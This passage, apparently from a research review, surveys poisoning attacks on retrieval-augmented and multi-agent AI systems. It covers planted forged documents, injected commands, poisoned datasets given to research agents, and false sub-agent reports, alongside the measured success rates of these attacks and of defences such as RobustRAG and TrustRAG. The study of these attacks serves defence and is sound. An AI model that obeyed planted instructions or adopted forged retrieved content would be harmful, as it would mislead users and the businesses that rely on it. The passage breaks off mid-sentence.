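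The simplest way to combine retrieved passages is a vote on a multiple-choice question. Answer A is guaranteed to win if its lead among the passages the attacker has not touched is larger than the number of poisoned passages, whatever the poisoned passages contain. Suppose eight of ten passages support A and two support B. If an attacker replaces two of A's passages with forgeries for B, A leads the untouched passages by four (6 to 2) and still wins the full vote by 6 to 4. If the attacker replaces three, A leads the untouched passages by only three (5 to 2), and the full vote is tied at 5 to 5.

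Because the proof depends only on vote counts, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including attacks by someone who knows the model, the defence and the question. Written answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same vote in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. To certify a question, the researchers work out every set of keywords that could remain after an attack and check that the model answers correctly from each.

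Xiang and colleagues tested this method with a small model, Mistral-7B, on 100 short-answer questions about recent news, using ten passages, one of them poisoned. They could certify 38% of the questions. Without an attack, the system answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. For about a third of the questions, it normally gave the right answer but had no guarantee. Its accuracy was 72% against the two attacks the team ran. This is much higher than the guaranteed 38% because the guarantee allows for the worst passage anyone could write.

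*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a newer, single-document attack against a defence modelled on RobustRAG and reported that it still succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of the target questions in three benchmarks. This does not contradict the theorem, whose guarantee does not cover questions where the honest passages disagree or too few of them contain the answer.

The guarantee holds only if the number of poisoned passages is limited and useful honest passages outnumber them. Xiang and colleagues have web search in mind, where many pages state the same fact and an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. But a company's document store may contain only one refund policy, and if the search returns that policy and one forgery, the vote is tied. Accidental errors can also break the limit. If eight web pages copied the same mistake, they would outvote two that had checked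 the fact.

The arithmetic also doesn't carry over to a model that reads all the passages together. Mohanty and colleagues at first calculated that their defence would hold as long as forgeries made up less than half of the retrieved passages. The thresholds they measured on three document collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. In a shared context, a persuasive forgery can count for more than one vote. They concluded that models must read passages in isolation to be independent, and that using different vendors is no substitute.

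Isolation also protects only the combined answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that each of RobustRAG's separate calls still reads raw text that may be poisoned. If a model in one of those calls could send emails, a hidden instruction might take effect before any vote. *Cordon-MAS* instead proposes converting the raw text into structured claims before any agent can act on it.

### The cost when an answer needs several passages

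Suppose one passage in the shop's policy lists kettles as small appliances, and another gives customers 14 days to return small appliances. A model call that reads only one of these passages cannot determine the return period for a kettle, so both calls produce "I don't know". A forged passage that answers the question directly may then produce the only vote.

RobustRAG can put several passages into each call, but this weakens the protection. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so two forgeries in different groups can corrupt half the votes. Xiang and colleagues found that groups of three recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy that one version of the defence had lost when there was no attack, but fewer questions could be certified. They tested only questions that a single passage could answer, and suggested splitting harder ones into parts. If the system split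 the question correctly and could certify the answer to each part, the final answer would also be safe, because each certificate holds whatever the forgeries contain. But a single uncertified part could cause the next search to look for the wrong thing.

The defence is also slower than ordinary RAG, taking between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long on the team's hardware. It can reduce quality even when nobody is attacking. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, had GPT-4o-mini write short biographies from ten retrieved documents, and another model scored the results out of 100. Ordinary RAG scored 81 and RobustRAG scored 61.

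Their own method scored 80. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another and gives that set to the model, so the final call can combine information. In their experiments, however, the team first removed any document that produced "I don't know", which could discard both halves of the kettle rule.

Shen and colleagues prove that, with at most a fifth of the documents corrupted, the chance of selecting only honest ones approaches 100% as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the program that detects contradictions makes few enough mistakes, and the allowed error rate falls as documents are added. The chance that the program wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 6.25% with eight honest documents and below 0.625% with 80.

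*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible combination of a fixed number of retrieved passages and looks for a point in embedding space that lies close to more than half of the combinations. Its proof requires a majority of the combinations to be free of poison, so the method tolerates fewer poisoned passages when the combinations are larger. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21 if three are. The same ten passages make 120 groups of three, of which only 56 are clean if two passages are poisoned, so the method can then tolerate just one.

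In *PRA-RAG*, Tan and colleagues guarantee an upper limit on how far poisoning can move the vector that represents the retrieved text, but a small movement does not ensure a correct answer. The method did well in their experiments, with 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one benchmark when a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later method with a certificate, was also tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document.

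### Scoring a failure path

Companies that cannot prove a system safe may want to estimate how much risk remains. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score for each path by which a failure could spread. They describe a path as a series of steps through seven layers of a system, such as data, computation and timing, with a type of failure at each step. The forged refund policy would begin as corruption in the data layer and continue into computation. The score for a path is

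R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K,

where F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ how exposed the path is, E how feasible the attack is, S how severe the final outcome would be, and A how much the damage widens along the way. K measures the effect of the controls. It is the probability of catastrophe under baseline controls divided by the probability under the controls being assessed, so a K of 2 means that they halve it. A model of the system moving at random between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained" supplies both probabilities.

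Karim and colleagues' composition theorem states that any valid path has a well-defined score. It assumes that each quantity in the numerator has a value for the path and that K is well defined, and the proof consists of substituting these values into the formula. The theorem therefore shows that the score can be calculated for both a warehouse robot and a bank's software agent, but the result may be wrong if any of the values are guesses.

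Karim and colleagues' bank example starts with a corrupted record or prompt in an agent that processes loan documents. Once the failure has entered the system, the model gives a 22% probability of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second. This path scores 966,412, while a path that ends in a warehouse robot collision scores 2,563,283. They say the scores are only for comparison and do not represent money or physical damage.

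Even the comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's. The researchers chose severity and amplification values for the robot whose product is 2.64 times the bank agent's, and the other differences almost cancel out. They also ran 5,000 simulations per case with varied parameter values, which shows how sensitive the scores are to those values but not whether the values are realistic.

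The formula also multiplies the quantities in its numerator as if they were independent, which Karim and colleagues list as a limitation. They warn that overlapping controls need to be modelled jointly to avoid counting their benefit twice. In the layered defence that Mohanty and colleagues tested, for example, crediting the second and third layers separately would have overstated the protection once forgeries got past the first.

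The theorem also covers only one path at a time. The shop's forgery can reach a payment through a fresh search or the saved note. An engineer could score both paths, but the framework has no rule for combining the scores when both paths start from the same forgery.

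## Experiments that plant false documents in a search index

Formulas for how failures spread need measured rates, and researchers have mostly measured the retrieval rate and the adoption rate. In a typical experiment, they add false texts to a document store, ask the questions those texts target, and measure how often the system gives the attacker's answer. This attack success rate combines retrieval and adoption, so it does not show on its own whether an attack failed because the system didn't retrieve the false texts or because it retrieved them but didn't adopt their answer.

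Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, state two separate conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must rank high enough to enter the context, and it must then steer the model to the attacker's answer. A forged refund policy might rank first but fail to change the model's answer because the genuine policy appears beside it. Even a convincing forgery might never be retrieved.

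### Five texts among millions

Most later studies compare their attacks with PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng, Binghui Wang and Jinyuan Jia introduced in 2024. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) copies its set-up, using 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google, and 5,233,329 for HotpotQA. Researchers who reuse the attack usually plant five texts per question. With 100 target questions, that makes 500 planted texts, or about one in every 5,000 passages in the smaller document store.

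Even a small share of planted texts can be enough to change the model's answer, because the search reduces millions of passages to a handful. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) re-ran PoisonedRAG using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the top five search results across all questions. The model gave the attacker's answer to 62% of the questions and the correct answer to 27%. On HotpotQA, planted texts made up all of the top five results, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time.

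Zou and colleagues had reported higher rates with PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available. The difference seems to come from how often the model adopts the planted answer. When Zhang and colleagues used a more capable model, GPT-4.1, to write the planted texts, success on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84%, even though slightly fewer of the texts appeared in the search results.

### Success depends on what else is in the store

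The 2025 benchmark covered 13 attacks and seven defences. Its most informative test added correct passages to the store. PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with five extra correct passages per target question, and to 3% with 30. These additions amounted to only 500 and 3,000 passages in a store of 2.7 million, but they competed with the poisoned passages for the same five places in the retrieved results. For most of the questions, the system had retrieved only one passage that supported the correct answer from the original store.

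The high success rates of earlier work therefore depended partly on a lack of competing evidence. But the 3% figure overstates how well this defence would work in practice, because Zhang and colleagues had a model write the extra passages for exactly the questions under attack, and a company would not know which questions to protect. A newer attack, CorruptRAG-AK, still succeeded 20% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from Bing searches, with 30 extra passages per question. The shop's document store is more like the original one than the enriched one, because the shop has one refund policy and no reason to write 30 versions of it.

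Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested all 432 combinations of seven system design choices on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. The answering model mattered most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which was more inclined to give no answer. Compared with keyword search, vector search lowered attack success by 7 points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 14. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a planted one by 9 points. Chunk size made little difference.

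Adding a clean second copy of the store reduced attack success by about 4 points, but poisoning that copy as well increased it by 6 points. A backup therefore offers no protection if it automatically takes in the same forged file.

These averages hide large interactions, the strongest between the dataset and the retriever. The ranking of retrievers can also change with the attack. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted texts tuned against vector search in a store of 67,941 documents from a security forum. Vector search alone returned the planted texts in 38% of 50 attacks, and adding keyword search cut this to zero. When the texts were tuned against both kinds of search, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded. On Wikipedia passages, none of 25 attacks succeeded with any kind of search.

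### One planted document per question

Five planted texts can push every genuine passage out of the results, but a single text usually has to persuade the model alongside genuine passages. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case on four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Its attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question, succeeded on 30–46% of the Natural Questions set. A planted document ranked first in 90% of PoisonedRAG's searches on that set, compared with 47% of ToxicRAG's, but the higher rank did not make up for the less persuasive text.

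The indexes were much smaller than the benchmarks' full collections. For Natural Questions, each index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and all 100 planted documents, so almost half of its contents were false. The MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. There the search returned a planted document for 66% of questions and the attack succeeded on at least 61%, so the models gave the false answer more than nine times out of ten when a planted document was returned.

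Lu and colleagues ran each test once. In their main results, Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 88% of the questions from Natural Questions, but a separate run with nominally the same settings produced 71%. This 17-point gap is wider than ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest rival attack, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. The study is therefore weak evidence about which attack is best, though it is good evidence that one document can be enough to make a model give the attacker's answer.

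### Re-ranking stops the older attacks

Many commercial systems re-rank their search results before passing them to the model, a step that most of the early experiments left out. Yang and colleagues added a re-ranker trained only on harmless examples. For each of 500 questions per benchmark, they planted five texts, fetched 100 passages and had the re-ranker keep the best five. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B, re-ranking cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73% to 35%, and that of planted commands, which tell the model what to answer, from 67% to 2%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 33% to 37%.

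Part of the benefit may come from another step. Before scoring, the team adjusted all candidate passages to remove an artificial advantage that planted texts had in matching the question. A standard re-ranker would not include this adjustment. However, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports that existing attacks became much weaker under realistic chunking and re-ranking.

Both papers then present attacks designed for the tougher conditions. Yang and colleagues' attack, P³A, succeeded 72% of the time despite the re-ranker, and 59% of the time with a single planted text. A version that needs no access to the re-ranker's internals reached 63%. Re-ranking is worth having for its accuracy alone, but the large drops in attack success apply to attacks that were not designed with it in mind. The test system was also weak, since it answered about six in ten questions incorrectly before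 any attack.

### What other defences cost

Researchers have tested several defences against both older and newer attacks. The simplest rewords the user's question before searching, so that planted texts may no longer match it. A perplexity filter removes passages to which a language model assigns low probability. RobustRAG, the method with a certificate, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. TrustRAG groups similar passages, discards suspicious groups, and tells the model to use its own knowledge along with the remaining passages. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

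| Defence | PoisonedRAG, tested by Zhang and colleagues | P³A with a re-ranker, tested by Yang and colleagues | Time per 100 questions in the P³A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 72% | 3 minutes |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 64% | Not reported |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | Not run; scores for planted and genuine texts overlapped heavily | Not reported |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 69% | 25 minutes |
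| TrustRAG | 5% | 48% | 17 minutes |

The two tests used different answering models, so differences between the columns may not be due to the attacks alone. RobustRAG's poor result is compatible with its guarantee, which holds only when honest passages outnumber planted ones. In the P³A test, planted texts took most of the five places.

TrustRAG has the best results in the table, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often reduced accuracy when there was no attack. In many settings its accuracy was well below that of an undefended system, and most of the drops exceeded 20 percentage points. According to the logs, it often deleted all five passages even when all were genuine, so the model had to answer from memory. This can work for questions about famous people and films, which a model may have learned about in training, but it would not work for questions about a shop's refund policy.

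*GuardRAG* (2026) includes a measure that would reveal this problem, the share of harmless retrieved documents that a filter removes. Accuracy on a clean store would also help reveal it, and some defences score very badly there. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a defence for a system that answers questions about building regulations. Its retrieval-stage checks left clean accuracy unchanged on one search path and cut it by 32 points on another. Every configuration with the generation-stage checks lost between 58 and 74 points of clean accuracy.

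Other defences mainly add time and computation. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, report that a consistency check by a language model cut the success rate of an adapted attack from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a check that answers the question again with each retrieved document left out in turn, which takes six times the computation for five documents. This check has yet to be tested against PoisonedRAG. *Cordon-MAS* objects more generally that filters rely on poison being detectable before the model uses it, while attackers can write texts specifically to evade detection.

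### Research agents and a poisoned dataset

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) examines how false data affects a whole research task, rather than a benchmark question with a short answer. The researchers copied real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two altered versions of each dataset, supporting opposite false conclusions, and added misleading descriptions. They then asked three agents to research the topics: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The requests never mentioned a dataset, and the author who wrote them worked independently of the one who altered the data.

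Each request came in three forms, from a single neutral sentence to a long prompt that called for critical analysis. Five repetitions of every combination made 450 runs. The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of the runs. False findings reached the write-up with no caveat in 49.56% of all runs, and with a caveat or some suspicion about the data in another 9.78%. The opposite versions succeeded about equally often, so the agents were not simply accepting whatever fitted their prior beliefs.

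The implied adoption rate is the share of retrievals that led to full success:

0.4956 / 0.8422 ≈ 0.59.

Agents that had the poisoned data therefore accepted it without reservation 59% of the time. If partial successes count, the figure is 70%.

The attack failed completely in 183 runs, but in 71 of these the agent never downloaded the poisoned dataset. Some agents used search terms so broad that the dataset appeared far down the results, and others used terms so narrow that they missed it. Almost two-fifths of the apparent resistance was therefore a failure to retrieve the dataset rather than good judgement, and would disappear if the attacker's data ranked higher.

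The wording of the request also had a large effect. Poisoned conclusions appeared in 61% of runs with the neutral request and 27% with the critical one. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this kind of resistance to agents not retrieving the data, but in their own results, lower retrieval seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The share of runs that retrieved the data fell from 91% to 77%, while the share of those runs with a poisoned conclusion fell from 68% to 35%. If retrieval had stayed at 91%, the critical request would still have reduced poisoned conclusions to about 32%.

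The agents dropped the data more often because it seemed too limited for the methods the request called for than because they had spotted the manipulation. They flagged something wrong with the data in only 6% of all runs, usually describing the problem as an honest mistake, and the critical wording did not reliably increase this rate. Having the genuine dataset as well did not always help. Some agents questioned the genuine dataset's methods while accepting the altered copy, and one asserted that the altered copy came from a pre-registered study, although its description included no such claim.

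The 84% retrieval rate may not hold on the open web. The team kept the false data in private repositories to avoid spreading it, and told the agents to search first with a special tool that listed private and public datasets together. The agents still had to choose from many results.

In 450 further runs, the team tested two countermeasures. When the system was instructed to behave like a rigorous, critical scientist, the attack still fully succeeded in 17% of runs. Adding an audit of each dataset's origins and contents reduced that to zero, although false findings still got through with caveats in 9% of runs. The audit also advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its most informative check compared the dataset with others on the same subject, which only works if genuine data is available. The team did not test attackers who had prepared for the audit.

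### Security agents and false write-ups

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) focuses mainly on the availability of contrary evidence. The researchers studied agents that look for weaknesses in software and consult other people's write-ups for guidance. The tasks were 11 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find and exploit a deliberate weakness. For each challenge, the researchers wrote a plausible guide containing a false claim, and counted the claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on it.

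To test whether the agent would adopt the false guide, they gave it to the agent directly in some runs, together with the challenge files. In others they put it into a store of 8,651 write-ups, removed any correct guides that would have competed with it, and let the agent search and use its tools.

Agents rejected false claims that they could check against the challenge's code. When they could recognise a falsehood only from background knowledge, the result depended on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted. Every model believed false claims about the behaviour of outside software, which the agents could not inspect in their files. In a comparison with no competing source, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted all nine false claims they received, and Claude adopted all five. After adopting a false claim, the agents dismissed a real weakness,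 pursued one that did not exist, or tried to exploit the right one with a method that could not work.

The same pattern appeared with 11 real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. It accepted false claims about seven that became public after its training data ended. The last case, a flaw in the database software Redis, was also recent, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject a false claim that an earlier model had accepted.

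Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to categories partly by whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the match between evidence and adoption is less impressive than it looks. In one challenge, the agent rejected the false claim during the full search test because the local code contradicted it, yet the paper also lists that claim among those that agents could not check and adopted every time. The different test conditions may explain this, but then the category depends on more than the claim itself. Sorting the claims before running the agents would be a stronger test. The basic finding is still plausible, and it agrees with the effect of adding correct passages in the 2025 benchmark.

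The researchers also tried telling agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. On five challenges, this reduced adoption from 100% to about zero, because the agents relied on the source code instead. Retrieving several write-ups helped when some were correct. Neither method supplies a missing fact. If the shop's search returns only the forged policy, an assistant could label the 90-day rule as unverified, but it would still need staff to tell it the real rule.

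### What the experimenters decided in advance

All these studies begin with the false document already in a place that the system searches, so they measure what happens next but not how often an attacker manages to plant one. In some of their tests, Park and colleagues also guaranteed that the agent read the document, so those results are adoption rates and would overstate the success of a complete attack.

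Benchmark attackers usually know the exact question as well. Real users phrase things in their own way, often halfway through a conversation. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues spread a question over several turns and had the system rewrite the last turn before searching. Attacks became less effective. The research-agent experiment is more realistic in this respect because its attacker never saw the requests.

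Many of the other results come from small or older models, but newer models will not necessarily resist every kind of poisoning better. Among the ten models in the 2025 benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant to planted commands, which succeeded 65% of the time against it and 94% against GPT-4o-mini. The difference was much smaller for PoisonedRAG's false statements, which succeeded 56% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% against GPT-4o-mini.

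Finally, the researchers wrote or altered all of this material to mislead. An outdated policy that someone forgot to delete has not been tuned to rank first or to persuade, so these success rates do not apply to it. But it did come from the company, so a check of its origin would find nothing wrong.

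## Experiments on errors passed between agents

Most experiments with planted documents end when one model has answered a question. If that model is a sub-agent, its answer goes to an orchestrator that usually has not seen the documents. It then also matters how often the orchestrator passes on an error (the relay rate) and whether the whole system does worse than its strongest model working alone. Single-model experiments cannot make that comparison. If the system does worse, testing only its strongest model would overstate the system's safety.

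### One forgery, with and without a sub-agent

Wang and Mannby made this comparison with 180 fictional facts, which no model could know from its training. In one, Kessa Lorn designs the Velra compact while Kessa Cole surveys a nearby road, and the system has to search a folder of files and say which of them designed the compact. The genuine record stayed in the folder beside the forgery, so a careful reader could always find it. The researchers counted a failure only when a system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forged answer when it was present.

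The forgeries included a notice presented as a correction to the genuine record, a note in which a senior archivist said that earlier readers had misread that record, and several later sources that repeated the false version. A "combined" attack put all of these into a store of 35 files. Each forgery had the two warning signs described earlier, an impossible date and a missing reference line, except for one version of the correction notice, which had neither. The researchers also tried a planted command addressed to the reader, which failed in every system they tested.

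In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Anthropic's Opus 5 and the weaker reader was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows the number of failures on the 180 facts.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker reader alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
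| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | Not run | 128 | Not run |
| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | Not run | 173 | Not run |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, repeated claims | 0 | Not run | 0 | Not run |
| Codex, combined | 99 | Not run | 122 | Not run |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | Not run | 180 | Not run |
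| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | Not run | 180 | Not run |

The combined forgeries misled Opus 5 once when it read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku read them for it. In Codex, the archivist's note caused no failures without delegation and 44 with it. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, the 75 and 44 failures fell to 0 and 1. Delegation over a store without forgeries caused no failures in either product, so delegation alone does not explain the failures. The sub-agent's weakness probably does. In the researchers' own simpler test program, repeated false sources caused 553 failures in 900 trials with weaker sub-agents and 11 in 540 with equal ones.

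The task description also differed between the arrangements. A model reading the files directly had to choose between two names, while an orchestrator wrote its own instructions and typically asked the sub-agent to summarise the files. This difference is unlikely to be the main cause, because equally strong sub-agents also worked from an orchestrator's instructions and hardly ever failed.

Testing the orchestrator alone would have missed the problem, but testing Haiku, the weaker reader, would have given some warning. It would also have made the combined system look less safe than it was, since Haiku failed on 136 facts by itself and the system failed on 75. The title *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* is therefore too strong for this case, although it fits the archivist's note, where the system did about as badly as the weaker reader.

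### When delegation makes little difference

The paper's summary reports almost no failures by strong orchestrators in over 1,000 trials, but this total includes only trials with forgeries that they resisted. Adding up all the trials in which an orchestrator read the files itself, including those in the researchers' own program, gives 686 failures in 2,340 trials. More than half of these failures involved the correction notice without warning signs. Believing such a notice is not obviously a mistake, since real archives issue corrections.

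Without delegation, Codex's orchestrator also accepted 172 of the 180 correction notices that did have warning signs, so a weaker reader could do little further harm. Delegation raised the number to 180. It makes a large difference when a careful reader would spot the forgery and the sub-agent does not.

Wang and Mannby also required the orchestrator to delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and instructing it to delegate in Codex. Their results therefore show what happens when an orchestrator depends on a report, but not how often it would depend on one if delegation were optional. The exact counts are also uncertain, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

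The effect also appeared in small tests with other kinds of files, namely an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. Across these, the combined forgeries caused failures in none of the 59 direct trials and 32 of the 60 delegated ones. The effect did not appear in a code repository, which the researchers suggest is because a single text search there is enough to check a claim. If so, the danger depends on how much effort it takes to look at the original as well as on which model reads it.

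### What a sub-agent's report leaves out

Haiku's reports on the combined forgeries often failed to mention the missing provenance, which Opus 5 always noticed when it read the files itself. The system failed after 54 of the 84 reports that did not mention the missing provenance (64%) and after 21 of the 96 that did (22%). Even the lower rate was well above the rate when the orchestrator saw the files, since it then failed only once in 180 trials.

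The pattern was much weaker for the archivist's note. The system failed after 13% of reports that omitted the problem and 7% of those that mentioned it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third factor might also explain the stronger pattern. For example, a more convincing forgery might lead Haiku both to omit the warning and to state the false answer more firmly.

Delegation may also reduce checking. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the combined forgeries itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby propose that delegating gave it fewer chances to compare the forgery with the genuine record. They present this as a hypothesis, because testing it would require forcing or forbidding that comparison while keeping everything else the same.

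Other studies show that summaries lose this kind of information even when nobody has planted a forgery. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through chains of 100 model calls, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. An average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Human readers still rated the resulting texts more credible than the originals.

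Few real systems have 100 steps, and the instruction encouraged each model to leave things out. Still, a single summary can remove an important label. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that ordinary summarisers, with no attacker involved, lost the "unverified" status of a claim in 10–13% of cases. In the shop, "90 days, according to an unsigned draft" could become "90 days" in the same way.

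Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether sending provenance along with a claim helps. They passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five steps, and at each step a small model wrote a summary for the next. When the same model did all five steps and passed on only text, 62.7% of the final claims kept their original meaning. When five different models did the steps, the share fell from 93.5% after the first step to 31.3% after the last.

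In a second version, the model passed on each claim in a structured record with its source, evidence and status. About 97% of the claims then kept their meaning through five steps by the same model, and between 84% and 94% of outputs at each step preserved the whole record. Part of this improvement may come from the format, because a model may copy a claim into a labelled field instead of summarising it. Since an unsupported claim is still unsupported when it arrives unchanged, the record helps only if the agent that receives it acts on the status. Cao and Dou did not test whether agents do this.

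### How often the next agent repeats an error

Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, the agent that gives the final answer. They measured the relay rate, which is the share of the worker's errors that the aggregator repeated. The five models they tried as the aggregator, from three companies, repeated 751 of 757 errors (99%). When no attacker misled the worker, the same models made no errors in 780 trials.

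The 99% relay rate mainly reflects a system in which one report is the only evidence, rather than extreme gullibility in the aggregator. The aggregator received neither the original passage nor the attack, and its training could not supply the answer to a question about an invented story.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise real research papers and nineteenth-century novels with the help of a sub-agent, and put a false claim into the sub-agent's summary. For example, one summary said that *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, used convolution instead of attention. On average, the false claim reached the final answer in 40.1% of cases. In another test, where models answered questions about long documents from a sub-agent's report, the figure was 94.7%.

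Prior knowledge may not explain this difference. In the second test, models adopted the false claim 91.9% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without the report. A more likely reason is that a model can leave a doubtful claim out of a summary but has to accept or reject it when answering a question about it.

Models sometimes pass on an error even when their reasoning mentions a problem. In tests with a corrupted calculator tool, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they gave the wrong result. Yet across the calculator and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted corrupted content included a warning to the user. Yang, Song and colleagues did not report this comparison for sub-agents, but if sub-agents behaved the same way, the next agent would receive the error without being told about the conflict.

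The evidence is less clear on whether models trust text more because it comes from a sub-agent. In one simulation by Wang and Mannby, models adopted a forged report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result and 46% when the same words came as a message from a fellow agent. Yang, Song and colleagues found that models adopted false summaries at almost the same rate from a tool result (39%), a user message (37%) and text under a context heading (37%). For wrong calculations, however, the rate was 40% from a tool and only 2% from a user. How much the source matters therefore seems to depend on the task.

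A stricter message format does not correct errors. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing 12 facts through six handovers in five formats, from free prose to JSON, a structured format with named fields. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format, while a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%.

Zeng then replaced one person's name halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name survived the remaining three handovers in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. The test shows that a channel designed to preserve facts will also preserve a false one. It does not show that models ignore contradictions, because nothing else in the message could have revealed the right name.

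### Checks that go back to the source

If the aggregator errs mainly because it cannot see the evidence, giving it the evidence should help. In the simulated chain, Wang and Mannby added a verifier that supplied the original passage to the aggregator. The five aggregators then made no errors in 780 trials, although the attacker still misled the workers as often as before.

The same idea worked less well with a real coding agent. Without a defence, the system failed on 15 of 40 facts. It failed on 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and on 1 when the only defence was an instruction warning that the store might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show which measure is better. When the researchers instead told the orchestrator to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 trials.

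The simulated verifier received the genuine passage, which a real one may not. In the shop, a verifier that repeated the original search might find the forged policy again and confirm it. The verifier needs to reach the official document by a route that the forger cannot influence, such as a fixed link to a file that only the legal team can edit.

General scepticism can also make a system less accurate when its sub-agents are right. When Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to compare sub-agents' reports with their own knowledge, adoption of false claims fell from 39.0% to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct reports also fell, from 68.1% to 63.7%. An instruction to verify conflicts with further tool calls kept accuracy at 69.9% but reduced adoption only to 35.2%. The effect in the coding agent was much larger, possibly because the agent could find the genuine record.

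Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how well checks catch ordinary mistakes. Their pipeline had four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. After the first step, the researchers altered 346 figures, for example by raising or lowering a dollar amount by 15–40%. They then asked GPT-4o to find suspicious claims at each stage without giving it the correct figures. It caught 72.0% of the errors just after the change and 50.9% in the final report. By then, a false cost might have become a percentage and then part of a sentence about the company's difficulties. The pipeline's own reviewer had no source documents and could check only whether the report was internally consistent.

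In a further test, a simple program compared figures with reference values. Without this program, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. Checking after every handover reduced this to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, no agent followed the final check to correct the errors it found, so it could hardly have reduced the number in the report. A final check that sent the report back for correction might have done much better.

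As with the layered defence against forged documents, the checks did not fail independently. Those after the three handovers caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 89%:

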